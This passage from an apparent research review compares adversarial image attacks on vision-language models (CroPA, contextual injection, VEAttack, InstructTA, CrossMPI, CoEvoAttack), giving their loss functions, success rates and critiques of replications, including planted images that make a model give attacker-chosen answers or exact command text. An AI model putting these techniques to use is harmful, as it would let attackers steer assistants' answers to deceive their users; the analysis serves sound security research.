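CroPA also needs fewer steps than Multi-P. In the 2024 experiment, it passed 0.6 after 500 steps, whereas Multi-P needed more than 1,000. Mittal and colleagues found a similar overall trend, but the curves for individual tasks were unstable. An attacker who stops when the overall result looks good may therefore have an image that works less well on some tasks than an earlier version did.

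### Does CroPA cover more of the prompt space?

Luo and colleagues argue that the gain arises because the perturbed prompts cover more of the embedding space than the original ones, so the optimised image works for more inputs. They support this with a t-SNE plot, a two-dimensional map that places similar vectors near each other. The perturbed prompts hardly overlap with the originals in the plot. An ellipse around one prompt set and its perturbed versions is also larger than an ellipse around that set and a second set of ordinary prompts.

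This is weak evidence, because a t-SNE map mainly preserves which points are neighbours, so the area of an ellipse on it is a poor measure of the volume covered in the original space. The same paper reports that every perturbed token is still closer to its original token than to any other word, so the perturbed prompts have moved a short way from the real ones and have not reached the embeddings of different questions. Luo and colleagues read this as support for their account, because it shows that CroPA uses embeddings no text can express. However, the tests contain only text prompts, which are also what users type.

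A simpler explanation is that the perturbed prompts are hard cases. If the image produces the target even when the prompt makes it less likely, the target has enough extra probability that it can survive an ordinary change of wording. Luo and colleagues suggest something like this when they discuss the step size, and it fits their finding that the lowest loss did not give the best transfer.

Using a variety of real prompts still matters. On OpenFlamingo, CroPA with one prompt had a success rate of 0.44, well below the 0.56 of Multi-P with five. On BLIP-2 the rates were almost equal, at 0.60 and 0.58. Adding random noise of the same size as CroPA's perturbations to the prompt embeddings would help separate the two explanations. The noise should work about as well as CroPA if coverage explains CroPA's results, and clearly worse if difficulty does. Neither the 2024 paper nor the replication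 reports such a test.

### Adding two example images

Flamingo models can take a few worked examples, each with its own image, before the user's image and prompt. Both teams optimised their perturbations without examples, then tested them with two examples. Each cell shows how much adding the examples changed the success rate on OpenFlamingo.

| Prompts | Multi-P, 2024 | CroPA, 2024 | Multi-P, 2025 | CroPA, 2025 |
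|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.92 → 0.84 | 0.72 → 0.79 | 0.97 → 0.94 |
| Image-specific questions | 0.86 → 0.81 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.87 → 0.94 | 0.99 → 0.99 |
| Classification | 0.64 → 0.50 | 0.70 → 0.76 | 0.56 → 0.56 | 0.71 → 0.69 |
| Captioning | 0.31 → 0.25 | 0.34 → 0.26 | 0.29 → 0.00 | 0.42 → 0.03 |
| Overall | 0.62 → 0.54 | 0.74 → 0.70 | 0.61 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.66 |

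In the replication, two examples almost eliminated CroPA's effect on captioning prompts but barely changed it on other prompts. CroPA still beat Multi-P overall, so Mittal and colleagues count the original claim as confirmed. However, the captioning results contradict the 2024 figures, which showed a modest decline that was similar across prompts.

The collapse may be due to the worked examples, which show the model what an answer should look like. Examples with full captions would make the model more likely to write a sentence instead of the single word "unknown". The fall would be smaller for short questions, because their examples also have short answers. This does not explain why the fall was much smaller in the 2024 experiment, which used the same public model, and the cause of that difference remains unclear.

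The test also shows a limit of optimising over a list of questions. All ten prompts share the same surrounding context, so the optimisation does not cover changes in that context.

### Transfer to other images and models

CroPA optimises each perturbation for one image on one model. When Luo and colleagues tested their perturbations on different images as well as different prompts, the targeted success rates were all near zero. The rates were also near zero when perturbations were transferred between models with clearly different designs. Between BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, which share a design, CroPA reached 0.08 in one direction and 0.06 in the other, compared with 0.02 and 0.04 for Multi-P.

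Mittal and colleagues report much higher rates, including 0.51 for CroPA from BLIP-2 to InstructBLIP and 0.30 from BLIP-2 to LLaVA. These rates are for untargeted attacks, so they do not contradict the targeted results of 2024. Perturbations made on OpenFlamingo scored 0.00 on both BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP with every method tested, according to an appendix table.

Some of the untargeted success rates are surprisingly low. Multi-P perturbations made on OpenFlamingo supposedly spoiled only 1% of BLIP-2's captions. If one changed word counted as success, a perturbation of 16/255 should succeed more often. Mittal and colleagues describe success in one place as a different answer and in another as a failure to give the correct one, which may partly explain the low rates.

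Mittal and colleagues also trained a single perturbation on a collection of images and tested it on new ones. Its success rate in untargeted trials was 0.44. SCMix, which blends each training image with crops of itself and with a second image, raised this to 0.71. CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from another image into each training image, gave 0.56. These numbers are somewhat optimistic because they are the best rates over all checkpoints. Several of the reported rates are exact multiples of 0.05, so the number of trials may also have been small. An attacker who wants a chosen answer still has to optimise each image separately.

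### Injecting the target into the context

Yang and colleagues take a different approach to the same problem. Their method, the Contextual-Injection Attack, tries to overwrite what remains of the original picture's meaning. It pushes the model's predictions towards the target at three places in the input:

- The visual loss Lᵥ is low when the model predicts the target word at the positions of the visual tokens.
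- The text loss Lₜ is low when it predicts a false description, such as "This image shows a dog", at the prompt positions.
- The output loss Lₒ is low when it produces the target in its answer, as in the other attacks.

The total is a weighted sum:

L = α · (β · Lᵥ + (1 − β) · Lₜ) + (1 − α) · Lₒ

Yang and colleagues set both α and β to 0.6, so the weights are 0.36 for the visual loss, 0.24 for the text loss and 0.40 for the output loss. They chose these values from a search with the single target "dog". The attack uses all three losses to change only the pixels, and it leaves the user's prompt unchanged at test time.

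For the text loss, Yang and colleagues use meaningless padding characters such as "@", so the method doesn't depend on a large collection of questions. The average success rate on BLIP-2 ranged from 0.82 to 0.89 when only the character changed.

| Model | Single-P | Multi-P | CroPA | Contextual injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
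| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.59 |

These are averages over the paper's 21 one-word targets. Two Multi-P entries do not match the paper's results for its three groups of seven targets, which average 0.34 for InstructBLIP and 0.32 for LLaVA-1.5. On LLaVA-1.5, Multi-P beat CroPA for common objects, by 0.68 to 0.53.

On BLIP-2, contextual injection beat CroPA on 20 of the 21 targets. The exception was "bad", where it scored 0.37 and CroPA 0.63. Injecting the target at both the image and text positions seems essential. Using only the text positions averaged 0.45, close to the 0.49 for the image positions alone and well below CroPA. Using both averaged 0.84, and the gain over Single-P was much larger than the sum of the two separate gains. Yang and colleagues found that using both also made the target the most likely token at the position where the answer begins, but they do not explain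 why the two losses reinforce each other so strongly.

### A better starting point and a second loss

Mittal and colleagues extended CroPA in two ways, both of which use a picture of what the target text describes. They generate the picture by giving the target text, such as "bomb", to Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model.

Their first addition, semantic initialisation, uses this reference picture to choose CroPA's starting perturbation. They find this perturbation by adjusting the original image to reduce the mean squared difference between its image-encoder features and those of the reference picture. Mittal and colleagues present it as a replacement for CroPA's random start, although the algorithm printed in the CroPA paper starts from the unchanged image.

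The printed algorithm for the addition contains only the encoder loss, even in its second stage. Optimising an image with this loss alone would not directly push the model to output an exact phrase such as "I am sorry". The high exact-match rates therefore suggest that the experiments also used CroPA's language-model loss, as the name "CroPA+Init" implies.

| Target on BLIP-2 | Multi-P | CroPA | CroPA with semantic initialisation |
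|---|---|---|---|
| unknown | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| I am sorry | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| bomb | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| very good | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| too late | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

The baselines in this table are unreliable. For "unknown" and "I am sorry", the Multi-P and CroPA rows match the paper's OpenFlamingo rows to four decimal places in every column. Two such different models would not produce the same numbers by chance, so these are probably OpenFlamingo results under the wrong heading. Luo and colleagues measured 0.86 for CroPA on BLIP-2 with "unknown". Compared with that figure, semantic initialisation gains 0.04 instead of 0.13. On captioning, the increase is from 0.84 to 0.93, instead of from 0.42 to 0.93.

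The reported gains for the remaining three targets, between 0.06 and 0.09, do not clearly support the idea that the meaning of the reference picture matters. "Bomb" is easier to draw than "too late", yet both gained about 0.08. A measure of similarity between the perturbation and the text "bomb" rose only from 21.8 to 23.1. A run that starts from an unrelated picture would show whether the content of the reference matters or whether any well-chosen start in the encoder's feature space would work.

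The second addition to CroPA, value-vector guidance, is another loss term. In an encoder's attention layers, each image patch passes information to the others as a value vector. Mittal and colleagues optimise the perturbation so that, in the encoder's middle layers, the perturbed image's value vectors point in similar directions to those of the reference picture.

With the target "bomb", value-vector guidance raised CroPA's overall rate from 0.84 to 0.97 on BLIP-2 and from 0.82 to 0.93 on OpenFlamingo. The captioning rate on BLIP-2 rose from 0.70 to 0.98. The guidance also improved untargeted transfer between models, for example from 0.30 to 0.53 for attacks transferred from BLIP-2 to LLaVA. These are large gains, but the targeted tests cover only one target word, and it is a concrete one.

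The description of this method also contains errors. One equation defines the extra loss as a distance between the value vectors, and the next subtracts that distance from the total, so minimising the total would push the two images apart. The printed algorithm uses similarity instead of distance, which gives the intended direction. However, it moves the prompt embeddings to lower the loss, while CroPA moves them to raise it. The baselines raise doubts here too, because in three of the four prompt groups the CroPA row for OpenFlamingo with "bomb" has the same figures as the Multi-P row for BLIP-2 with "very good".

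Mittal and colleagues needed over six hours to run CroPA on 50 images, or about seven minutes per image, using 95% of the memory on a 48 GB graphics processor. Semantic initialisation adds 20 to 25 seconds per image, roughly 5%, but they report that it also reduces the number of steps needed. The computing time is short for an attacker who plants a few images, but it grows in proportion to their number because the perturbations do not transfer between images.

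### Two papers with opposite rankings

Yang and colleagues found contextual injection clearly better than CroPA on BLIP-2. Mittal and colleagues found it far worse, and worse even than Multi-P.

| Attack on BLIP-2 | Yang and colleagues, average | Mittal and colleagues, average | Yang and colleagues, "bomb" | Mittal and colleagues, "bomb" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-P | 0.471 | 0.710 | 0.543 | 0.750 |
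| CroPA | 0.675 | 0.796 | 0.707 | 0.843 |
| Contextual injection | 0.835 | 0.370 | 0.936 | 0.420 |

The choice of targets cannot fully explain why the ranking is reversed, because it is also reversed for "bomb" alone, on the same model and with the same budget. Different targets could still explain a gap between the averages. Yang and colleagues average over 21 single words, while Mittal and colleagues do not name the targets behind their averages. The five BLIP-2 targets that Mittal and colleagues list elsewhere would give CroPA a mean of 0.817, not 0.796, so the reported average must cover a different selection or come from other runs.

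The averaging method matters even less. Yang and colleagues treat all questions as one group, whereas Mittal and colleagues count general and image-specific questions separately. Doubling the weight of questions in the 2024 results would change contextual injection from 0.835 to 0.806 and CroPA from 0.675 to 0.626, without changing the order.

The matching rule is a more promising explanation. Mittal and colleagues use exact match. Yang and colleagues state no such rule, and one of their examples of a successful attack is the answer "A dog in this image" for the target "dog", which would fail under exact match. Contextual injection may be especially likely to produce such answers, because it pushes the model's predictions towards whole sentences like "This image shows a dog". If so, exact match would count many of its effective attacks as failures.

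However, a looser rule can only raise CroPA's score, and CroPA scored lower in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. For "unknown" on BLIP-2, they measured 0.555, while Luo and colleagues measured 0.86 with exact match, so something else must have lowered the result. The two experiments used different images. Yang and colleagues also list a step size of 0.05, about 50 times the prompt step that worked best in the joint version of CroPA, but they do not say whether they used it for the baselines. If they did, it may have weakened CroPA.

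Mittal and colleagues' run of contextual injection is also in doubt. They give no settings for it, so we cannot check whether they used the recommended weights, step size and padding. Their average of 0.370 happens to equal the Single-P average in the original paper. Contextual injection adds two losses to the usual one, so a result no better than the simplest baseline may mean that the attack did not run as intended, but a genuine failure to replicate would give the same result.

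In both papers, the method that the team proposed or built on performs better, and the competing method does much worse than its developers reported. Two teams' work supports the OpenFlamingo results for CroPA, but neither method has equally clear confirmation on BLIP-2, where the replication's baselines are in doubt. Settling the ranking would require running both attacks on the same images, prompts and targets, with each team's recommended settings, and scoring every answer under both matching rules.

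### Newer models and longer conversations

All the success rates above come from models released in 2023. The OpenFlamingo checkpoint that Luo and colleagues link to has "deprecated" in its name.

*Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) describes an attack on recent open models that deals with a related problem. The attacker perturbs an image and puts it online, and a user later adds it to a conversation with the model. The model answers normally for several turns. When the user asks about a topic the attacker chose, such as which stocks to buy, the model gives the attacker's answer, for example to buy GameStop shares.

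CroPA is designed to produce the same text under every prompt, so a user would notice it as soon as the model answered "unknown" to two unrelated questions. The newer attack has to change only the answers on the trigger topic, even though earlier turns of the conversation have altered the context. The paper reports that the attack remains effective after a long conversation on several recent open-weight models. Sensitivity to changing text therefore does not by itself protect newer models, but the result doesn't show how well CroPA or contextual injection would work on them.

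## Attacks on the image encoder that use no prompt

The attacks described so far use a gradient that changes with the prompt. An attacker can avoid this dependence by optimising only on the image encoder's output, because the encoder in a design such as LLaVA's never receives the prompt. Mittal and colleagues used a loss of this kind to choose a starting point for CroPA, but it can also be the whole attack.

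Let Z(x) be the features that the encoder computes from image x, and D a measure of distance between two sets of features. An untargeted attack moves the features away from those of the original image:

maximise over δ: D(Z(x + δ), Z(x)), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

A targeted attack moves them towards those of another picture, y:

minimise over δ: D(Z(x + δ), Z(y)), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Neither objective contains a prompt or a target text. The attacker needs the encoder's weights but not the language model's, a setting that many papers call grey-box. The altered features are the same whatever the user asks, but the language model may use different parts of them for different questions.

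### Matching the features of a target

This approach goes back to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023), which attacked models such as MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA without using their weights. It optimised images on public encoders, including CLIP, whose image and text encoders give a picture and its caption similar vectors. The attacker starts from a target sentence. One method, MF-it, makes the attack image's vector more similar to the sentence's. The other, MF-ii, turns the sentence into a picture with a text-to-image model, then makes the attack image's vector more similar to that picture's.

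Zhao and colleagues preferred not to rely on MF-it alone, because other research suggested that such encoders treat a sentence as an unordered collection of words. In their measurements on one version of CLIP, an unrelated photograph had a similarity of 0.14 to the target sentence, and a picture generated from the sentence had 0.31. MF-ii images reached 0.30, but MF-it images reached 0.57, far higher than the generated picture. A score that high may partly reflect quirks of the encoder that other models do not share, which is some reason for caution about MF-it.

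In one example, MiniGPT-4 received a perturbed picture of a girl and an elephant among sunflowers, with "A robot is playing in the field" as the target text. It described a robot when the user asked what was interesting about the image, and its answer to a follow-up question about whether such scenes are common was also about robots. This example comes from a longer version of the attack, which adds a stage that refines the image by querying the victim model and comparing its answers with the target. Those queries include a prompt, so only the first stage is prompt-free.

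### Why patch features differ from the summary feature

CLIP's image encoder outputs a class token and a grid of patch features. The class token is a single vector that summarises the whole image, which CLIP compares with captions. The patch features consist of one vector for each small square of the image. LLaVA's language model receives the patch features, not the class token.

An attack on the summary vector can thus meet its objective without much changing the patch features, which the language model uses. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound on this change. If an attack moves the summary vector by some amount, the patch features move by at most about 3/√n times that amount, where n is the number of patches. In the paper's experiments √n is 16, so the patch features move less than a fifth as far as the summary vector. Comparing this with a direct attack on the patch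 features assumes that the direct attack would move them as far as the other attack moves the summary vector, which a real optimisation may not achieve.

They also show that if the connector is a matrix W whose smallest singular value σ is above zero, any change in the patch features Z also changes the visual tokens H = W·Z that the language model receives. The visual tokens move by at least σ times as much as the patch features, because σ is the least factor by which W stretches any vector. The language model's answer may still stay the same.

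The VEAttack objective therefore uses only patch features and minimises the cosine similarity between their perturbed and original values. An experiment on LLaVA-1.5-7B supports this choice. The perturbation budget was 4/255, a quarter of the budget in the CroPA experiments, and lower scores mean a stronger attack.

| Features attacked | Captions (COCO) | Questions (VQAv2) | Object presence (POPE) |
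|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 74.5 | 84.5 |
| Summary only | 25.5 | 50.0 | 59.1 |
| Summary and patches | 10.5 | 42.0 | 46.0 |
| Patches only | 7.1 | 38.4 | 42.8 |

The caption score is CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption resembles those written by people and can exceed 100. POPE tests whether the model can tell if a named object is in the picture, and its score combines precision and recall. Adding the summary vector to the objective weakened the attack on every task, presumably because some of the limited perturbation went into changing that vector, which LLaVA does not use.

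The distance measure matters about as much. With Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity, the caption score fell only to 39.6. Mei and colleagues suggest that Euclidean distance lets the attack concentrate on a few feature dimensions that the connector may be insensitive to. In their table, Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between distributions, lowered the VQAv2 score to 33.2, compared with 38.4 for cosine similarity, although they describe cosine similarity as the best choice throughout.

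### How VEAttack performs on different tasks

The main experiment used OpenFlamingo-9B and the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5, with 500 images from each dataset and 100 PGD steps. The table gives averages over the three models at 4/255.

| Task | Clean images | Attacked images | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, COCO | 104.8 | 5.8 | 94.5% |
| Captions, Flickr30k | 71.6 | 5.1 | 92.9% |
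| Questions about text in the image, TextVQA | 33.3 | 8.1 | 75.7% |
| General questions, VQAv2 | 66.2 | 36.3 | 45.2% |
| Object presence, POPE | 78.1 | 49.0 | 37.3% |

VEAttack almost destroys captions but leaves more than half of the original accuracy on general questions. The abstract's figure of 75.7% for question answering comes from TextVQA, so it overstates the effect on general questions. VT-Attack, an earlier encoder attack run for 1,000 steps in the paper's tests, was stronger than VEAttack on VQAv2, cutting the average to 26.5.

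Mei and colleagues attribute the gap between captioning and question answering to attention. Image tokens received an average attention score of 0.10 from the generated words in captioning and 0.08 on VQAv2, while instruction tokens received 0.35 and 0.47. The difference for image tokens is small, and part of the gap between the tasks may come from the scoring, because a model can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question but can't guess a caption. The steep fall on TextVQA fits this explanation, since a model can seldom guess the text on a sign.

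By contrast, when the same team attacked the whole model, optimising images for captioning with APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size, the images did little damage to question answering, and the reverse was also true. An attack with full access can still be stronger on the task it was optimised for. A white-box ensemble of attacks reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's TextVQA score to zero and its COCO caption score to 3.1, while VEAttack reduced them to 10.1 and 7.1. Covering the full TextVQA dataset would take an estimated 37.8 hours with the ensemble and 6.7 with VEAttack.

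Attacks that use no prompt still depend on the encoder used to optimise the image. Images optimised on ordinary CLIP at 16/255 lowered the caption score of Qwen-VL, which uses a larger encoder, from 138.5 to 131.2. Images optimised on FARE, a version of CLIP trained to resist perturbations, lowered it to 101.4. MiniGPT-4's score fell from 96.7 to 55.2 with ordinary CLIP and to 8.9 with FARE. Mei and colleagues argue that attacking a robust encoder requires larger changes in meaning, which also affect other encoders.

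### The same idea on newer models

*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) applies encoder attacks to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Granite-Vision-3.2-2B, FastVLM-7B and Phi-3.5-Vision. The loss is the mean squared difference between features. For an untargeted attack, this difference is zero at the original image, which is its minimum, so the gradient is also zero and gives the attack no direction. The attack therefore starts from a copy of the image with a tiny amount of random noise.

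The experiments used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each paired with a random second photograph as the target. After 50 attack steps, each model described the perturbed image in one sentence. A small language model then judged whether this description matched the target's description or, for untargeted attacks, whether it differed in meaning from the original image's description. The budgets of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 correspond to about 13, 26 and 51 levels out of 255. The largest is more than three times the limit in the CroPA experiments, and the perturbation is probably visible.

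| Model | Untargeted, 0.05 | Targeted, 0.05 | Targeted, 0.10 | Targeted, 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7% | 9.2% | 20.9% | 25.0% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8% | 41.2% | 47.1% | 45.9% |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8% | 26.4% | 27.7% | 29.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

Erasing the original content from a description was easy, but replacing it with chosen content was much harder. The differences between models may not reflect robustness alone. The models expose their features at different points, and Zini and colleagues had to adapt the attack to each one, so a low success rate could also mean that the attack matched a less useful set of features. The untargeted rates also lack a comparison with unperturbed images, for which the judge might sometimes report a difference too.

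Attacking only the encoder has the practical advantage of speed. On Qwen2.5-VL, the encoder attack needed about 100 seconds per image, whereas an attack through the full model ran for over 20 minutes without success. The experiment shows that encoder attacks work on models newer than LLaVA-1.5. But it used only prompts that request a description, so it doesn't show how those models answer specific questions about the same images.

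### Asking about something other than the attacked object

Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote the label of each COCO photograph's main object as a phrase, such as "a photo of a sheep", then perturbed the image so that CLIP no longer matched it to the right phrase. The attack did not use the user's later question, but it did target the main object.

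LLaVA-1.5-13B received the perturbed images and was asked to name the main object in one experiment and to answer questions from VQA-v2 in the other. CLIP's accuracy is the same in both experiments, which suggests that they used the same images. All figures are percentages.

| Attack and budget | CLIP finds the right label | LLaVA names the main object | LLaVA answers VQA-v2 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
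| None | 89.2 | 87.5 | 78.4 |
| PGD, 8/255 | 31.0 | 48.3 | 64.4 |
| APGD, 8/255 | 30.0 | 52.1 | 67.4 |
| PGD, 51/255 | 6.6 | 22.6 | 51.2 |
| APGD, 51/255 | 0.2 | 8.1 | 44.6 |

Under PGD at 8/255, LLaVA lost 45% of its accuracy on the main object and 18% on the varied questions. The attack affected its descriptions more. In a separate test, with images attacked through their captions, LLaVA wrote a sentence about each image, and a program checked whether the sentence matched one of that image's captions better than any other image's. The same attack reduced the match rate from 36.6% to 13.1%.

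Cui and colleagues conclude that a model resists the attack when the question is about something the attack did not target. In one example, the attack targeted the main object in the image, a plane. LLaVA then described the scene wrongly and got the plane's colour wrong, but still answered correctly whether the picture was taken at sunset. Across all questions, accuracy dropped most on those beginning with "what", such as what animal or what colour, and least on those beginning with words such as "is", "has" or "can".

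The examples are persuasive, but the comparison by question type is less so. Questions that begin with "is" or "has" usually have a yes-or-no answer, so a model could get many of them right without making out anything in the image. They can also be about the main object. Cui and colleagues acknowledge one case of guessing, when LLaVA answered "resting" to a question about why a cow was lying down. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions with pictures, PGD at 8/255 reduced accuracy only from 71.6% to 68.8%, and they note that the text of these questions is often enough to answer them. Testing the models with blank images would show how much of the remaining accuracy depends on visual information.

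In a further experiment, Cui and colleagues added a one-sentence description of the correct object to the prompt, which raised LLaVA's accuracy on the attacked images from 48.3% to 73.6%. BLIP-2's accuracy under the strongest attack rose to 98.4%, slightly above its score on clean images with the same hint. They suspect that BLIP-2 repeated the hint without using the ruined image. In measurements of prompt transfer, a prompt that contains clues to the answer can make an attack look weak even if the visual features are useless.

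VEAttack partly and indirectly confirms this. It too harmed captions more than answers, although its loss is not tied to any object. But answers were much less resistant to it. On the same LLaVA-1.5-13B model, VEAttack cut VQAv2 accuracy from 75.6 to 37.6 at half the budget, while the label attack cut it from 78.4 to 64.4. The samples and perhaps the prompts differ, but the gap is large. Much of the robustness that Cui and colleagues observed is therefore probably due to their attack targeting only CLIP's summary vector. A broad attack on the patches affects more questions, but still not all of them equally.

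### Guessing the hidden instruction

Some modules that encode visual information depend on the prompt. InstructBLIP's Q-former receives the user's instruction along with the image features and extracts the features relevant to it. *InstructTA* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) uses this module to attack models whose instructions are secret. The attacker knows the victim's image encoder and roughly what the service is for, but not its prompt or language model.

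The attack begins with a target text and proceeds in four steps:

1. Stable Diffusion makes a target picture from the text.
2. GPT-4 guesses an instruction to which the text would be a sensible answer.
3. GPT-4 rewrites the guess in nine other ways, which gives ten instructions in total.
4. At each PGD step, the attacker draws two of these instructions at random, one for the perturbed image and one for the target picture, and reduces the distance between the resulting Q-former features. The loss also includes Zhao and colleagues' MF-it term, which needs no instruction.

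The test used 1,000 images at 8/255, and GPT-4 judged whether the model's answer described the same things as the target text.

| Victim model | MF-it | MF-ii | InstructTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 40.1% | 41.4% | 51.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 23.3% | 22.3% | 30.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 12.1% | 12.8% | 16.4% |
| CogVLM | 7.1% | 6.3% | 10.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 1.8% | 1.0% | 4.1% |
| Otter | 1.7% | 1.8% | 3.7% |

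The attack works best on the first three victim models, which share the encoder that feeds the attacker's Q-former. It rarely succeeds on the other three, for which only the MF-it term uses the victim's own encoder.

Rephrasing the instruction adds much less when the loss includes the MF-it term. Without MF-it, the ten instructions raised success on BLIP-2 from 32.4% to 47.2%. With it, a single guessed instruction reached 50.4% and ten reached 51.9%, a gain of 15 images in 1,000. Fifty instructions gave 52.9%. Rephrasing probably adds less here because MF-it, which involves no instruction, already keeps the image from fitting one guess too closely.

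The test prompts were also very similar. All 11 ask for a general account of the picture, for example "What is taking place in this scenario?" or "What does this picture represent?" When Wang and colleagues shuffled them, so that each target text was paired with an instruction it was not written for, the number of successes on BLIP-2 rose from 519 to 561. They interpret this as evidence that the attack transfers across instructions. It also suggests that the 11 prompts are nearly interchangeable, so the test provides little evidence about more specific questions, such as how many windows a building has.

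### Hidden states and several tasks at once

Two attacks from 2026 aim to control more than the model's description of the image, and they treat the prompt in opposite ways. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CrossMPI, which is meant to change the task the model performs. For example, a user might ask about the colour of a car, and the model would reply as if asked which animal the picture shows.

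CrossMPI targets the language model's hidden states instead of the encoder's features. Hidden states are the vectors the model computes at each layer, and they combine information from the image and the text. One loss term makes the hidden states for the perturbed image and the user's prompt similar to those for a target image and the attacker's prompt. A second, standard term raises the probability of the desired answer, and a third suppresses fine-grained noise.

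To choose the layers, the team trained a small classifier on each layer's hidden states to name the animal in a picture, then changed the question. In one version of MiniGPT-4, accuracy at layers 13 to 15 fell by about 25% when they replaced "animal" with "plant", but only slightly when they reworded the question without changing its meaning. They inferred that the question starts to shape the visual information at these layers. But the choice of layers made little difference to the attack. Images optimised on the middle layers of one MiniGPT-4 version succeeded on another in 90.2% of cases, compared with 89.2% for early layers and 87.3% for final layers.

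Overall, CrossMPI succeeded in 66.4% of trials on models other than the one used for the optimisation. On COCO images the rate was 96.1% for BLIP-2 but only 12.8% for the newer Qwen2.5-VL. The attacker knows the user's question, optimises the image with it and submits the image with the same question, so these figures do not measure cross-prompt transfer. The users' prompts were visual questions, and the attacker's were "What is the animal in the picture?", with a sheep or a cat as the target, and "What is the object in the picture?", with a phone as the target. An image that looks like a sheep to the model could also produce the answer "sheep" to many questions. An older attack that only moves the image's embedding towards the target picture reached 89.3% on BLIP-2 with the same COCO images, so a successful answer does not clearly show that the model misinterpreted the question.

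*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves out the user's prompt and tests whether one adversarial image works on several tasks. Its attack, CoEvoAttack, averages the patch features inside an object's bounding box and moves this average towards the text vector of a new category and away from a set of vectors close to the old category. It changes only pixels inside the box. It also optimizes several perturbations in parallel, keeps the best third after each gradient step, and replaces the rest with random variations and mixtures of those it kept.

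The adversarial images came from Florence-2, with a perturbation budget of 32/255. The tests covered captioning, object detection, naming the object in a given region, and finding a named object. The last column counts the images for which the attack succeeded on all four tasks.

| Attack on Florence-2 | Captioning | Detection | Naming a region | Finding an object | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
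| MF-ii | 57.1% | 33.2% | 50.1% | 46.2% | 26.4% |
| Attack-Bard | 93.5% | 24.1% | 34.6% | 29.6% | 21.3% |
| CoEvoAttack | 70.7% | 61.1% | 84.6% | 62.8% | 44.3% |

Attack-Bard, an older method, would look best by far if only captions were tested, but it has the lowest rate of success on all four tasks together. CoEvoAttack's successes on the different tasks tend to fall on the same images. If they were independent, the product of its four rates would be only about 23%, roughly half the measured rate of success on all four. For those images, the model seems to represent the new object in a form that several tasks share. Still, the test covers only four fixed tasks about one object, and the attack failed on at least one of them for more than half the images. On two other multi-task models, UnifiedIO-2 and OFA, the same images succeeded on all four tasks in 51.0% and 22.4% of cases, respectively.

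### Freedom from the prompt and control over the answer

A feature attack determines what the picture seems to show, but the user's question determines the form of the answer, so no single output string is correct for every question. If the features of a photograph of a tank match those of an ambulance perfectly, the model should answer "an ambulance" when asked what the vehicle is, "no" when asked whether it is a tank, and a full sentence when asked for a caption.

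This is why the targeted tests above accept any answer with roughly the right meaning, whereas the CroPA experiments require the exact target text. CroPA made OpenFlamingo answer "unknown" to more than nine in ten general questions under the stricter rule, while the targeted attack on Qwen2.5-VL succeeded in at most a quarter of trials even under the looser one. The models and budgets differed, so these results don't show which method is better, but the objectives explain much of the difference in control. Some set of features might make a model answer "unknown" to any question, but an attacker would need the language model to find it, because no ordinary photograph depicts "unknown".

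The attacker also loses some control when turning the target text into a target image. In one failed InstructTA attack, the text mentioned two giraffes with a man and a woman, but Stable Diffusion generated three giraffes and one man, so the attack steered the features towards the wrong scene.

Which attack is better depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who wants to stop a model from reading an address in a photograph doesn't care what it says instead, so they can use an untargeted attack on patch features without guessing the question. An attacker who wants the model to issue a particular software command needs exact text, and therefore has to optimise through the language model with prompts close to those the user will type.

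## Whether attacks tuned for greedy decoding survive random sampling

An attacker who needs exact text, such as a software command, must get the model to choose every token in turn. Greedy decoding and random sampling choose tokens differently, so an image that always produces the text under greedy decoding can still usually fail under random sampling.

### From the loss to the probability of success

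Reversing the logarithm in the targeted loss L gives the probability of the whole target:

P(T | x + δ, p) = ∏ᵢ P(Tᵢ | x + δ, p, T₁ … Tᵢ₋₁) = e^(−L)

A model that samples at temperature 1, with no tokens cut off, outputs T with this probability, provided T includes the marker that ends the answer. Greedy decoding outputs T if each target token is the most probable one at its step, regardless of how large its probability is.

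Suppose a target has 50 tokens, and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.95 and one rival token the remaining 0.05. Greedy decoding always produces the target. Sampling at temperature 1 produces it with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities are squared and rescaled, so each target token has a probability of 0.95²/(0.95² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.997, and the target appears about 87% of the time.

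| Decoding rule | Target of 1 token | Target of 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 100% |
| Sampling, τ = 0.5 | 99.7% | 87% |
| Sampling, τ = 1 | 95% | 8% |
| Sampling, τ = 2 | 81% | 0.003% |

For a one-token target, the choice of rule makes little difference here. For the long target it decides whether the attack works at all.

The assumption of a single rival token affects the result at temperatures other than 1. If 50 rival tokens share the remaining 0.05 probability equally, a temperature of 0.5 reduces their combined probability to almost zero, and the full 50-token target appears more than 99% of the time.

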